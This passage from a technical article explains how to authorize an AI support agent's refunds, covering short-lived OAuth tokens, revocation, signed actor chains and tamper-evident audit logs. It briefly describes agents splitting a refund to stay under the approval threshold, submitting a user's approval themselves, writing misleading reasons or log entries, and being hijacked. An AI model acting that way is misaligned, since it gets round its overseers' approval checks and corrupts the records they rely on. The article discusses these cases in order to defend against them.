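*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from Australia's cybersecurity center (ASD's ACSC, 2026) and its partners, makes similar recommendations. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, released it on May 1, 2026, with the National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026).

The agencies recommend replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that "expire when the job is complete". They also advise organizations to limit privileges to each subtask and revoke elevated rights as soon as that subtask ends. If an agent passes authority to another agent without approval, that delegation needs an explicit expiry time and a record of the chain of grants.

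The guidance sets no specific token lifetime, so the retailer has to choose one. It also advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. The retailer could argue that a £30 refund is low-risk, but under this advice a short-lived token wouldn't make an agent suitable for much larger payments.

### The load on the issuer

Short-lived baseline tokens need frequent renewal. If *N* agents work continuously and renew their tokens every *L* seconds, the issuer must process *N*/*L* exchanges a second. For 10,000 agents, that means about three a second with one-hour tokens, 33 with five-minute tokens and 167 with one-minute tokens.

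An agent should also renew a little early to avoid losing access during a task. Renewing five-minute tokens after four minutes raises the load from 33 exchanges a second to about 42.

The agent requests a new escalation token for each operation, so the number of exchanges depends on the number of refunds and not on the token's lifetime. If each of the 10,000 agents makes 40 refunds a day, together they need an average of about five refund tokens a second, whether each token lasts one minute or ten. The retailer can therefore give refund tokens very short lifetimes without overloading the issuer, as long as few of them expire before use.

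### Issuer outages

During an outage at the issuer, agents with short-lived tokens lose access sooner. If agents renew only at expiry and their renewals are evenly spread, a share *t*/*L* of them will have lost access *t* seconds after the outage starts, where *L* is the token lifetime in seconds. After ten minutes, one sixth of the agents with one-hour tokens will have lost access, while all those with five-minute tokens will have lost it within the first five minutes.

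When the issuer recovers, all the agents may ask for new tokens at once. An issuer that can process 200 exchanges a second would need 50 seconds to serve 10,000 agents. Agents that retry immediately can overload the issuer again, so each one should wait a random time before retrying, with the average wait increasing after each failure.

If services accepted expired tokens during an outage, an attacker could extend the life of a stolen token by knocking the issuer offline. It's safer to give the read-only baseline token a longer lifetime and let refunds wait. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default. If Dana's own session still works, she can make an urgent refund herself.

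### Clock differences

The orders service compares the token's `exp` time with its own clock. If that clock is 30 seconds slow, a 60-second refund token works for 90 seconds. If the clock is 30 seconds fast, the token works for only 30 seconds and may expire before an honest agent can retry.

The JWT standard lets services accept a token slightly after its expiry time, usually by no more than a few minutes, to allow for small differences between clocks. This allowance is reasonable for a one-hour token, but a five-minute allowance would let a 60-second token work for six minutes. The retailer should synchronize its servers' clocks and reduce the allowance for refunds to a few seconds. The exposure formula should use the token's lifetime plus the allowance.

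`expires_in` gives the token's lifetime from the moment the issuer generates the response, so the agent can start a timer when the response arrives and doesn't need an accurate clock. The response takes time to travel, so the agent should stop using the token a few seconds before the timer runs out.

### Informing services about revocation

A service that checks only a token's signature and expiry time doesn't contact the issuer, so it can't detect that the issuer has revoked the token. There are several ways to notify the service, with different delays.

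RFC 7009 defines the revocation request. The agent sends a token to the issuer's revocation endpoint and asks the issuer to cancel it:

```http
POST /revoke HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.retailer.example
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded
Authorization: Basic <agent's client ID and secret>

token=<escalation token>
&token_type_hint=access_token
```

The issuer checks that the token belongs to the client that sent the revocation request. It replies with status 200 even if the token was already invalid, because the token is unusable either way. The agent could send this request after the refund to revoke the token, which would otherwise stay valid for another 52 seconds. Dana can't use it to stop the agent because the token doesn't belong to her application. The retailer therefore has to give her a separate way to withdraw access.

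A revocation request changes only the issuer's records. If the orders service validates tokens without checking with the issuer, it will still accept the revoked refund token until it expires at second 180.

Introspection, which RFC 7662 defines, closes that gap. The orders service sends the token to the issuer and asks whether it is still valid. For a revoked token, the issuer replies:

```json
{ "active": false }
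```

For a valid token, the issuer's reply sets `active` to true and can include the scope, subject and expiry time. If the service checks the token with the issuer on every request, revocation takes effect almost at once, but each request has to wait for the issuer's reply. An outage at the issuer would then stop services as well as agents.

Services can cache introspection responses to reduce the load on the issuer, but this brings back some of the delay in revocation. Suppose each of the 10,000 agents makes one request a second. Without a cache, the issuer has to handle 10,000 introspection requests a second. If the services share a cache and keep each response for 60 seconds, the issuer handles about 167 a second, but a service may accept a revoked token for up to 60 seconds. The load and delay are then similar to those of one-minute tokens. The retailer could cache responses for read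 requests and check every refund with the issuer, since refunds are rarer and mistakes cost more.

A token status list lets services check many tokens without asking the issuer about each one. The issuer assigns each token a position in a list and publishes the list as a signed file, in which a single bit can show whether a token is valid. The service downloads the file and looks up the position given in the token. A list of a million tokens takes up 125 kilobytes before compression. If the issuer publishes a new list every five minutes and services keep each copy for another five, a revocation can take ten minutes to reach them. That delay may be acceptable for a baseline token that lasts several hours, but a refund token would expire long before services learned it had been revoked.

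With Shared Signals, a framework from the OpenID Foundation, the issuer notifies services of changes by sending signed messages called security events, so they don't have to ask. If the retailer disables Dana's account, the issuer can send an event reporting that her session has ended. The orders service can then refuse every token the issuer created for Dana before that time, including any it hasn't seen yet. The delay may be only a few seconds. Expiry is still needed as a fallback, because a message can get lost and the receiving service has to be programmed to act on it.

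| Method | Delay before the orders service refuses the token |
|---|---|
| expiry alone, or a revocation request that only the issuer records | the rest of the token's life |
| introspection for every request | almost none |
| introspection with cached answers | up to the time the service keeps an answer |
| token status list | up to the publication interval plus the time the service keeps the list |
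| Shared Signals event | often seconds, but the rest of the token's life if delivery fails |

These delays begin when the retailer revokes the token, so they don't include the time it takes to notice a theft, which accounts for 600 of the 660 seconds in the exposure example. Faster delivery would therefore shorten that exposure only slightly. It helps more when the retailer knows the exact time of the change, as when Dana resigns or withdraws her approval.

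### Revoking everything that depends on a grant

Revoking one token often isn't enough. If Dana leaves the company, the retailer has to end her agent's baseline token, any refund tokens, requests that are waiting for her answer and permissions that the agent has passed to helpers. This is cascading revocation. How far it should spread depends on what has happened:

| Event | What the retailer should revoke |
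|---|---|
| Dana withdraws her approval of the £120 refund | the refund token and the transaction token for that refund |
| Someone steals the agent's key | the agent's tokens for every employee, and the key itself |
| Dana leaves | all tokens and pending approvals that depend on her authority |

Token exchange doesn't automatically link a new token to the original, so the issuer has to record which token led to which. It can, for example, give each grant an identifier and copy it into every token issued under that grant. The issuer can then revoke the identifier, and services can refuse every token that contains it. Zhou and Zhang write that withdrawing a user's authorization in MiniScope also invalidates the session tokens that depend on it.

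Shared helpers complicate revocation. Suppose the support agent and the marketing agent both use a helper that looks up delivery dates. If the retailer revokes the support agent's access, the helper should lose the authority it got from that agent but keep what it got from the marketing agent. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that represents delegations as a graph and revokes individual links. A shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent path of authorization is still valid. In the retailer's case, the helper's remaining access should cover only marketing tasks.

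Some tokens, such as the narrowed copies of a Biscuit token that an agent makes for its helpers, never appear in the issuer's records. The issuer can still invalidate these copies by revoking the original, provided that services check the original's identifier when they receive a copy.

### Limits on renewal

A refresh token would defeat the purpose of limiting a refund token to 60 seconds. With a 90-day refresh token, the agent could obtain up to 129,600 refund tokens in succession, and Dana would have approved only the first. The issuer should never return a refresh token with an escalation token. Jones and colleagues allow refresh tokens in an exchange when a client needs access after the original credential is no longer valid, such as when the user is offline. They recommend that deployments document when clients should expect a refresh token, so the retailer should document this ban.

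Sometimes the agent needs a replacement for a legitimate reason. If its connection failed from second 121 to second 185, the refund token would have expired before the agent could use it. The issuer could create another one without asking Dana again, under these conditions:

- her approval hasn't lapsed
- the order, amount, card and agent are the same
- the new token has the same transaction identifier, so the orders service can't pay twice
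- the issuer hasn't already created more than, say, two replacements.

Baseline tokens need renewal during an ordinary working day, but renewals should eventually stop. The retailer could end them eight hours after Dana logs in, however active the agent has been. A limit based only on inactivity is weaker, because a thief can keep the credential valid by using it. *AI Agents and the OAuth Trust Problem at Scale* (2026), from the security vendor Netskope, reports that major business platforms often have only an inactivity limit or keep credentials valid by default until someone revokes them. Netskope estimates that a company with 1,000 employees, five agents each and ten grants per agent would have 50,000 active tokens. The inputs are rough, but people can't be expected to review every token by hand at that scale.

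### Operations that outlast their tokens

Suppose a manager approves refunds on 400 orders after a product recall, and the work takes 40 minutes. A single 40-minute token would let the agent issue all the refunds, but someone who hijacked the agent in the first minute could misuse the token for the other 39.

A better method is to store the approval as a job at the orders service. The job lists the orders and amounts, identifies the manager and has a deadline. The agent needs a short-lived token only to start the job. The orders service then processes one refund every six seconds, and before each payment it checks that nobody has canceled the job. If the manager cancels after 15 minutes, 150 customers have received their refunds and the service doesn't make the other 250 payments.

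The transaction token draft is compatible with this. Tulshibagwale and colleagues note that even when a long-running process starts an operation, the resulting token should be short-lived. The orders service can request a separate 30-second token for each refund, so no token has to last for the whole job.

This method moves trust from the agent to the stored job. Anyone who can edit the job can add orders or change amounts, so the orders service has to protect it as carefully as it protects refund tokens.

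### Changes between the check and the payment

The issuer checks Dana's limit at second 120, and the orders service pays after second 125. If the retailer lowers her limit to £100 in between, the refund token is still valid but no longer reflects company policy. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Because the token expires after 60 seconds, a lower limit takes full effect within that time, a delay the retailer can probably accept.

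Changes to the order while a request awaits approval are more dangerous. While Dana was considering the agent's request, a colleague on the phone might have refunded the same £120. The orders service can't detect this from the transaction identifier, because the colleague's refund has a different one. It has to use a single database operation to check how much of the order's price is still refundable and record the new refund.

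What a name refers to can also change after approval. If someone changes the stored card after Dana approves, the words "original payment card" in the refund token still match, but the money goes to a different card. The token could instead contain a fingerprint of the card's record, and the service could compare it with the current record before payment. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called ZTAC that works on this principle. It identifies the exact object before authorizing an operation, then checks at the time of use that the operation reaches the same object.

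Rashidi identifies "authorization is checked once and trusted forever" as one of four root causes of the problems in his survey of coding agents. One example is lingering authority, where a permission for one subtask stays valid after the subtask ends. PORTICO, a system in the survey, gives agents time-limited permissions and withdraws each one as soon as its subtask ends.

The survey also includes a benchmark of 66 tasks in which an agent could act on information that had since changed. Such flaws appeared in 12% of the agent's recorded runs. Combining three defenses (rewriting prompts, monitoring for changes and merging the check and the action into one tool) reduced this to 8%. Because some flaws remained, the retailer probably shouldn't rely on the agent to notice that an order has changed. The orders service can check this more reliably because it holds the current record.

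The joint guidance gives a hypothetical case close to the retailer's. A company's agent sorts support tickets and looks up account information. It receives broad access at startup and keeps relying on those old authorization decisions. An attacker who has compromised a scheduling component uses those decisions to reach sensitive account functions, then moves on to the billing and refund agents. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend checking identity and authorization for each request at a central policy decision point. For refunds, the exchange already does much of this, and introspection at the moment of payment would cover the last 60 seconds.

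Even an immediate revocation can't undo every action. Zhou and Zhang point out that its effect depends on how far the operation has progressed. If Dana changes her mind at second 122, the retailer can revoke the unused refund token. At second 127, the orders service has to cancel the request, because revoking the agent's token won't stop a payment already in progress. By second 129, the customer has the money, and the retailer would have to ask for it back.

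The hardest case is a payment with an unknown outcome. Suppose the connection to the payment provider fails at second 127. Revoking the token prevents a retry but doesn't show whether the provider made the refund. Until the orders service confirms the outcome, the £120 should still count toward the agent's daily budget.

An agent may also respond to a timeout by changing its plan, which ordinary retry systems don't account for. Zhou and Zhang warn that it might split a request or switch to another tool. The support agent could send three refunds of £40, each with a new transaction identifier and too small to need Dana's approval. The customer might then receive £240. To prevent this, the orders service should block all further refunds on order 4417 until the payment provider confirms what happened to the original one.

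## Audit records that link an action to its authorization

Suppose an auditor asks, three months later, why the retailer refunded £120 on order 4417. Every token involved expired long ago, so the answer has to come from logs. The auditor needs to find out:

1. who the agent was working for
2. which agent acted
3. what it requested, and why
4. which version of the policy decided the request
5. who approved it
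6. what token the issuer created
7. what the orders service did.

The agent has the reason for the request, the issuer has the decision and the approval, and the orders service has the payment details. Each should write its own record and include a shared value that lets the auditor match the three.

### Three records of one refund

The shared value is the transaction identifier, `refund-7d1c`, which the orders service created in its signed challenge. The agent's record could be:

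```json
{
  "recorded_by": "support-agent",
  "time": 1790000125,
  "txn": "refund-7d1c",
  "working_for": "dana",
  "instruction": "deal with today's complaints",
  "evidence": "complaint-3316",
  "reason": "lamp arrived broken",
  "requested": { "action": "refund", "order": "4417", "amount": "120.00 GBP" },
  "token_hash": "9f2c..."
}
```

The issuer writes the longest record:

```json
{
  "recorded_by": "issuer",
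  "time": 1790000120,
  "txn": "refund-7d1c",
  "user": "dana",
  "agent": "support-agent",
  "challenge": "challenge-5f20",
  "policy_version": "refunds-41",
  "policy_hash": "<hash of the rules>",
  "inputs": {
    "order": "4417", "amount": 12000,
    "user_limit": 50000, "agent_limit": 20000
  },
  "approval": { "id": "approval-81b3", "by": "dana", "time": 1790000118 },
  "decision": "issue",
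  "token_id": "token-c93e",
  "token_hash": "9f2c...",
  "token_expires": 1790000180
}
```

The orders service adds what happened to the money:

```json
{
  "recorded_by": "orders-service",
  "time": 1790000128,
  "txn": "refund-7d1c",
  "user": "dana",
  "agent": "support-agent",
  "token_hash": "9f2c...",
  "done": { "action": "refund", "order": "4417", "amount": "120.00 GBP" },
  "payment_reference": "pay-90b2",
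  "result": "paid"
}
```

A search for `refund-7d1c` returns all three. If one is missing, the auditor loses different answers:

| Missing record | What the auditor can't establish | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| agent's | what Dana told the agent to do, and why it requested a refund | an approved refund with no explanation |
| issuer's | which policy version decided, whether Dana approved, and exactly what the token allowed | a payment made with a token that the orders service accepted |
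| orders service's | whether the customer got the money, and how much | permission for a refund that may never have happened |

The agent's record is the weakest evidence of the three because a hijacked agent can write anything in it, but it is still worth keeping to show what the agent claimed. The agent also shouldn't choose the transaction identifier, because a hijacked agent might attach the identifier of an approved refund to a different refund.

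The retailer doesn't have to wait for an auditor to compare the records. A daily check could look for these mismatches:

- A payment without an issuer record suggests that the orders service accepted some other credential, such as an old API key.
- A token without a payment may mean that the refund failed or that the agent never used its permission.
- Two payments with the same identifier mean that the single-use check failed.
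- A payment larger than the approved amount means that the orders service didn't enforce the token's details.

The audit log should include refused requests too. If the agent asks for £250 and then £190 on an order worth £40, the refusals may be the only sign that someone has hijacked it.

### Replaying the decision

The policy hash lets the auditor confirm that an archived copy of the rules matches the one used to decide the request. The auditor can then run those rules again and compare the results.

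*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes AgentBound, a system that checks each proposed action against the authority delegated to the agent, the owner's rules for its behavior, and the target site's description of what the action does. AgentBound applies the strictest result. It then creates a receipt that contains the action, the identifier of the delegation, the version and hash of the owner's rules, the version of the site's description, and the results of the checks. The agent signs the receipt, and AgentBound then signs both the receipt and the agent's signature. Any later change to the action or the decision invalidates the signatures.

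In an example from the paper, an advertising agent tries to launch a campaign. Its delegation permits this, but version 3 of the owner's rules requires a review, so the receipt lists human approval as a condition. AgentBound creates the receipt before the action, so the receipt can't show that anyone approved the campaign or that the agent launched it. For the refund, a receipt like this could replace the decision part of the issuer's record, but the retailer would still need to record Dana's approval and the payment.

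An auditor can't replay a decision from the policy hash alone if the rules depend on data that changes. Suppose that a month after the refund, the retailer cut Dana's limit to £100. An auditor who ran the original rules with the current limit would get a denial and might conclude that the issuer had made a mistake. The issuer therefore records the limits it used. If the policy has a daily budget, the issuer also needs to record how much the agent had already refunded that day.

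Kaul and colleagues report no measurements. They define a benchmark for the share of correct decisions, the share of violations that get through, the rate at which receipts verify, and the delay, but leave the results to a future release. They also assume that agents can't bypass the system and that someone else stores the receipts securely.

### When the records list only Dana

With impersonation, an auditor who reads only the orders service's record will conclude that Dana made the refund herself. The issuer authenticated the agent before creating the token, so the auditor can find the agent's name in the issuer's record, as long as that record still exists and both records contain `refund-7d1c`. If the agent used Dana's own login token instead, no exchange took place, and the issuer's records can't identify the agent.

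The token's `client_id` claim identifies a registered application, which is not enough to fill the gap. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) points out that several agents can share one registration. If the retailer registered its support application once and ran ten agents under that registration, all ten would have the same `client_id`.

### Nested actors

A second agent makes the record harder to keep. Suppose the support agent hands refunds over to a payments agent, which exchanges the token it receives for one that the orders service accepts. The new token could contain:

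```json
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payments-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outermost `act` identifies the current actor, and each nested `act` identifies an earlier one. Under RFC 8693, the IETF's token exchange standard, a service must base its access decisions only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". So if the payments agent may refund up to £1,000, the orders service can't use the inner `act` to apply the support agent's £200 limit. The issuer has to enforce that limit from its own records before it creates the token.

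Token exchange can preserve this history, but whether it does depends on the issuer. RFC 8693 permits a new token to list earlier actors but doesn't require it. In one of its examples, a service calls a second service, which exchanges the token so that it can call a third, and the issuer lists both callers in the new token. Some papers claim that token exchange loses the history. Prakash, for example, writes that it produces a new token with "no record of the original authorization chain". This is true of some deployments, but even an issuer that leaves earlier actors out of the token can keep them in its log.

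### Truncated and false chains

A chain can lose its earliest actors if the issuer records only the current actor or drops the oldest ones to keep the token small. An agent can also cause this loss. If the payments agent ignores the token it received and requests a new one under its own name, the new chain starts with the payments agent, and nothing in the request shows that the support agent was involved.

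A chain can also contain false entries. The token has only one signature, the issuer's, so the support agent's name in the inner `act` is only as reliable as the issuer. A compromised issuer could add an agent that took no part in the refund. An uncompromised issuer could also mistakenly confuse two companies' agents that are both called `support-agent`, or let a marketing agent join a chain it doesn't belong to by exchanging a token issued for the payments agent.

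McGuinness's draft, from April 2026, deals mainly with truncation and ambiguous names:

- Each actor must have both an `iss` and a `sub`, which distinguishes the retailer's `support-agent` from another company's.
- Each actor should have a type, such as `ai_agent` or `service`. A service with different rules for different types should treat an unlabeled actor more strictly.
- An issuer that adds an actor must keep the whole earlier chain beneath it, without changes.
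- Each issuer sets a maximum length. If a new actor would make the chain too long, the issuer must refuse the request instead of shortening the chain.

Under the last rule, a refund may fail because it has passed through too many agents. To make this less likely, McGuinness recommends that software for use across organizations support chains of at least four actors.

The draft doesn't protect against a dishonest issuer, because only the issuer of the latest token vouches for the earlier actors. A companion draft, the IETF's *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026), acknowledges that one organization can't independently verify which keys earlier actors used in another. Another draft, on IETF actor proofs, has each new actor sign its own step and links the signatures together. The IETF's *OAuth Chain Delegation* (2026) instead puts the detailed history in a separate `delegation_chain` claim alongside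 `act`. None of these proposals is an agreed standard.

### Chains that the actors sign

The most detailed proposal is the June 2026 draft *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), which defines six profiles. The choice of profile determines how much of the actor chain a token reveals, and whether the issuer alone vouches for the chain or each actor also signs its own step.

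| Actors listed in the token | Issuer vouches for the chain | Each actor also signs |
|---|---|---|
| all | `declared-full` | `verified-full` |
| a selection, or none | `declared-subset` | `verified-subset` |
| the current actor only | `declared-actor-only` | `verified-actor-only` |

All tokens for one task keep the same profile and chain identifier, `acti`. With a full profile, the orders service may use the whole chain in its decision, which RFC 8693 alone doesn't allow. The service could then apply the support agent's £200 limit even though the payments agent presents the token.

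Prasad and colleagues give an example for each level of disclosure. Before an emergency change to a production system, the deployment service needs a record showing that an engineer started the change and two other people approved it. In a bank's payment pipeline, the fraud-scoring service needs only confirmation that the sanctions-screening service called it, so listing every earlier program would reveal the bank's internal controls for no benefit. A company reviewing a confidential acquisition might hide its departments from one another but show the chief executive more of the chain.

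With a verified profile, the payments agent's exchange works like this:

1. The payments agent checks the token it received from the support agent.
2. It signs a step proof that contains `acti`, a fingerprint of the earlier steps, Dana as the subject, both agents' names, the target service and the time.
3. The issuer checks the signature and the time, and confirms that the support agent's token was meant for the payments agent.
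4. The issuer computes a new fingerprint, signs it and puts it in the new token.

If *p*ᵢ is the proof for step *i*, *c*ᵢ is the fingerprint after that step and H is a hash function, the calculation is, in outline:

*c*ᵢ = H(*c*ᵢ₋₁, H(*p*ᵢ))

Changing an early proof changes its fingerprint and the fingerprints of all later proofs. A dishonest issuer would also need an actor's key to add that actor if it took no part. An actor and its issuer can still collude to create false tokens, but missing or inconsistent proofs make this easier to detect afterwards. The subset and actor-only profiles give weaker evidence because an actor signs only the part of the chain that it can see.

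The verified profiles also depend on storage, because the fingerprint covers the exact bytes of each proof. An auditor needs the original proofs and the public keys in use at the time. Prasad and colleagues therefore expect issuers to keep the proofs, a reference to each token and its predecessor, the authenticated actor, the requested target and the times.

The chain doesn't cover the final step of the refund. An actor joins the chain when it exchanges a token to call another agent or service, so receiving the request doesn't add the orders service. The draft's optional signed acknowledgment shows that the recipient accepted responsibility for the request, but doesn't prove that it paid the customer. The draft also has no standard way to reassemble work that splits into branches. If the support agent assigns one refund to each of two helpers, the auditor has to use the issuer's log to connect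 their separate chains.

According to Prasad and colleagues, plain token exchange can be enough within one organization with one issuer, if services consider only the immediate token and nobody will later need proof of what each agent did. Dana's original refund involved only one agent and comes close to this case, and the three log records cover it. Signed chains are more useful when several agents share the work or when the auditor can't simply trust the issuer.

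### A signed record that travels with the task

*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes the Human Delegation Provenance protocol, which keeps the delegation history in a document separate from the access token. Agents pass this document along with the task, but it doesn't grant access to anything.

At the start of a session, the issuer creates the document and signs it. It contains Dana's identifier, her instruction in ordinary language, limits such as the permitted tools, and a session identifier. Each agent then adds an entry, or hop, with its name, the time and a summary of what it is doing. Let *s*₀ be the original signature, *h*ᵢ an earlier hop including its signature, and *u*ₙ the new hop before anyone signs it. The new signature is:

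*s*ₙ = Sign(*k*, [*s*₀, *h*₁, …, *h*ₙ₋₁, *u*ₙ])

Because each signature covers everything before it, changing the support agent's hop invalidates the payments agent's signature. A service can check the whole document with the issuer's public key, the session identifier and a clock, without contacting anyone. The document records the history with a summary of each step, whereas the `act` claim contains only identities.

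In the current version, *k* is the issuer's key for every hop. A valid hop therefore shows that someone recorded it with that key, not that the named agent took part. Using the issuer's key also weakens the promise of working offline, because agents must either contact the issuer to add each hop or share its key, which would let any of them forge entries for the others. Dalugoda plans to give each agent its own key in the next version.

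The verification steps also cannot detect the removal of the last hop, because they check for gaps, duplicates and excessive length, and removing the last hop creates none of these. If the payments agent deleted its own entry, the document would seem to end with the support agent. The auditor could detect this only by comparing the document with another record, such as the orders service's.

The document lasts 24 hours by default, so a single document could cover Dana's instruction to deal with the day's complaints. Her approval of the £120 refund would need a second document that refers to the first. When two people approve an action, the second person's document can refer to the first person's in the same way.

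Dalugoda says ten hops take under 2 milliseconds to verify and occupy 4–8 kilobytes, but reports no experiment behind either figure. He also cites the 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 deployed agent systems, only one of which signed its requests cryptographically. A retailer that wants signed hops from other companies' agents may therefore have trouble getting them.

### From the retailer to another company

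Suppose an outside seller supplied order 4417 and must refund it through its own service. The support agent passes the request to the payments agent, which contacts the seller. The seller has its own issuer, which trusts the retailer's issuer to identify employees and agents.

The refund token from the earlier example won't work, because the issuer tied it to the support agent and the orders service. Dana's approval has to cover the new route, so the approval page should show her both agents and the seller. The refund then takes these steps:

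1. The support agent gets a token whose audience is the payments agent and passes it on.
2. The payments agent exchanges that token at the retailer's issuer for a grant, a short-lived signed JWT addressed to the seller's issuer.
3. It presents the grant to the seller's issuer.
4. The seller's issuer checks the grant, applies the seller's own policy and returns an access token.
5. The payments agent uses that token at the seller's refund service.

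This pattern of getting a grant from one issuer and using it at another comes from an IETF draft on identity chaining, which Prasad and colleagues summarize. The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant is one specific type of grant, which an issuer creates through token exchange. McGuinness's draft adds rules for representing agents in it. With those rules, the grant for this refund could contain:

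```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.retailer.example",
  "aud": "https://auth.seller.example",
  "sub": "employee-7f3a",
  "txn": "refund-7d1c",
  "act": {
    "iss": "https://auth.retailer.example",
    "sub": "payments-agent",
    "sub_profile": "ai_agent",
    "act": {
      "iss": "https://auth.retailer.example",
      "sub": "support-agent",
      "sub_profile": "ai_agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The example leaves out the expiry time, the refund details and the payments agent's key. `employee-7f3a` is an alias for Dana, because the seller doesn't need her name. Some information reaches the seller more reliably than the rest:

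| Information | At the payments agent | At the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's identity | in `sub` | an alias, which the retailer can match to her |
| payments agent | the current actor | the current actor |
| support agent | in the inner `act`, if the issuer keeps it | in the inner `act`, if both issuers keep it |
| £120 and order 4417 | in the token, if the issuer copies the details | only if the seller's issuer understands and enforces them |
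| `refund-7d1c` | if the issuer copies it | if the two companies agree to use it |
| Dana's approval and the policy version | in the retailer's log | still only in the retailer's log |

The refund limits need the most care. If the seller's issuer ignored an unfamiliar amount field, the payments agent could receive a token for a refund of any amount. The Actor Chain draft requires an issuer that doesn't understand a restriction to either keep it in a form that still limits the new token or refuse the request.

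If the seller's issuer replaces the alias with another, the Actor Chain signatures don't prove that both aliases refer to Dana. The issuer therefore has to record which alias it replaced, and the retailer has to record who `employee-7f3a` is.

The seller can prove that the retailer's issuer vouched for the request, but needs the retailer's log to show that Dana approved it. The retailer needs the seller's log to show that the customer got the money. Their contract should require both companies to use the same transaction identifier, share the relevant records in a dispute and keep them for the same period. If the seller deleted its logs after 60 days, the auditor who arrived after three months could trace the refund only as far as the grant.

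### Keeping the logs safe

The logs shouldn't contain complete tokens, because a thief could copy and use them. The records above contain a hash of the token instead. All three programs can calculate this hash because each has the token at some point. The auditor can match the hashes, but nobody can use one to make a refund.

Hashing protects tokens because nobody can guess a valid issuer signature or a long random string. It protects names and email addresses poorly, because an attacker can hash a list of every employee's address and look for matches. The retailer can instead identify people in the audit records by random identifiers, and keep the list that matches identifiers to names in a separate database that fewer people can read.

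RFC 8693 recommends that tokens contain only the minimum necessary data, and the same principle suits logs. The agent's record refers to `complaint-3316` instead of copying the complaint, which might include the customer's address or health details. Dalugoda suggests opaque identifiers for the same purpose. His protocol also allows an agent to remove the section about the person before forwarding the document, but the original signature then no longer verifies. A language model writes the record's reason field and may repeat anything it has read, so that field needs particular attention.

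An intruder who makes a fraudulent refund may also try to edit the log. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. If *r*ᵢ is record *i*, the log stores with it:

*g*ᵢ = H(*g*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

Changing one record changes every later value. The chain alone doesn't stop an intruder who controls the whole log, because they can recalculate it or delete the most recent records. The retailer should regularly send the latest value to a separately controlled system. If it does so every minute, an intruder can rewrite at most about the last minute of records without contradicting a stored value. The method can't detect a record that was false when the program wrote it.

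Hash chains conflict with deleting personal data, because removing a record breaks the chain. The retailer can instead store the personal details and a random value outside the chain, and put only a hash of the two combined in the chained record. When the retention period ends, it deletes the details and the random value. The chain still verifies, and nobody can recover the details by testing guesses against the hash.

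The retention period depends on how long after a refund someone might question it. Prasad and colleagues recommend keeping the evidence for the lifetime of the longest-lived relevant token plus an audit period that each organization chooses. For a 60-second refund token, the audit period makes up nearly all of the retention period. The retailer must keep old policy versions and public keys for just as long, because the auditor needs them to check the hashes and signatures.

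If the orders service's clock were 15 seconds slow, it would record the payment at second 113, five seconds before Dana approved it, and the auditor might conclude that the agent had paid before asking. The token hash shows that the approval came first, because the orders service couldn't have received a token before the issuer created it. Time stamps are useful for finding records, but links between tokens are better evidence of the order of events.

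### A wrong refund with a complete record

Suppose the lamp was never broken and the customer sent a doctored photograph, so the retailer shouldn't have paid the refund. The auditor would still find three matching records, an intact log and valid signatures. The records accurately show that the issuer granted permission for a £120 refund after someone approved it through Dana's account, and that the orders service made the payment.

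The records contain little about Dana's judgment. The issuer requested her approval at second 5 and received an answer at second 118, but she may have spent most of that time on the phone. A saved copy of the approval page would show what information she had, but not whether she read or understood it. If the agent could operate her browser, it might have submitted the approval itself.

The agent's stated reason is also weak evidence, because the model may have written a plausible explanation that had little to do with why it requested the refund. Dalugoda acknowledges that a manipulated agent can add a genuine hop with a misleading summary, and that the protocol can't detect this. Prakash's protocol requires a reason for each delegation but checks only that the field isn't empty, so "routine refund" would pass. The protocol's optional completion record, in which an agent reports the result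 of its work, is the agent's own account unless another party confirms it.

The auditor can judge the refund better from what the agent received than from what it wrote, so the retailer should keep the original complaint and photograph, with restricted access, and put a hash of each file in the agent's record. If the photograph turns out to be doctored, the retailer can search for its hash to find any other refunds that relied on the same file.
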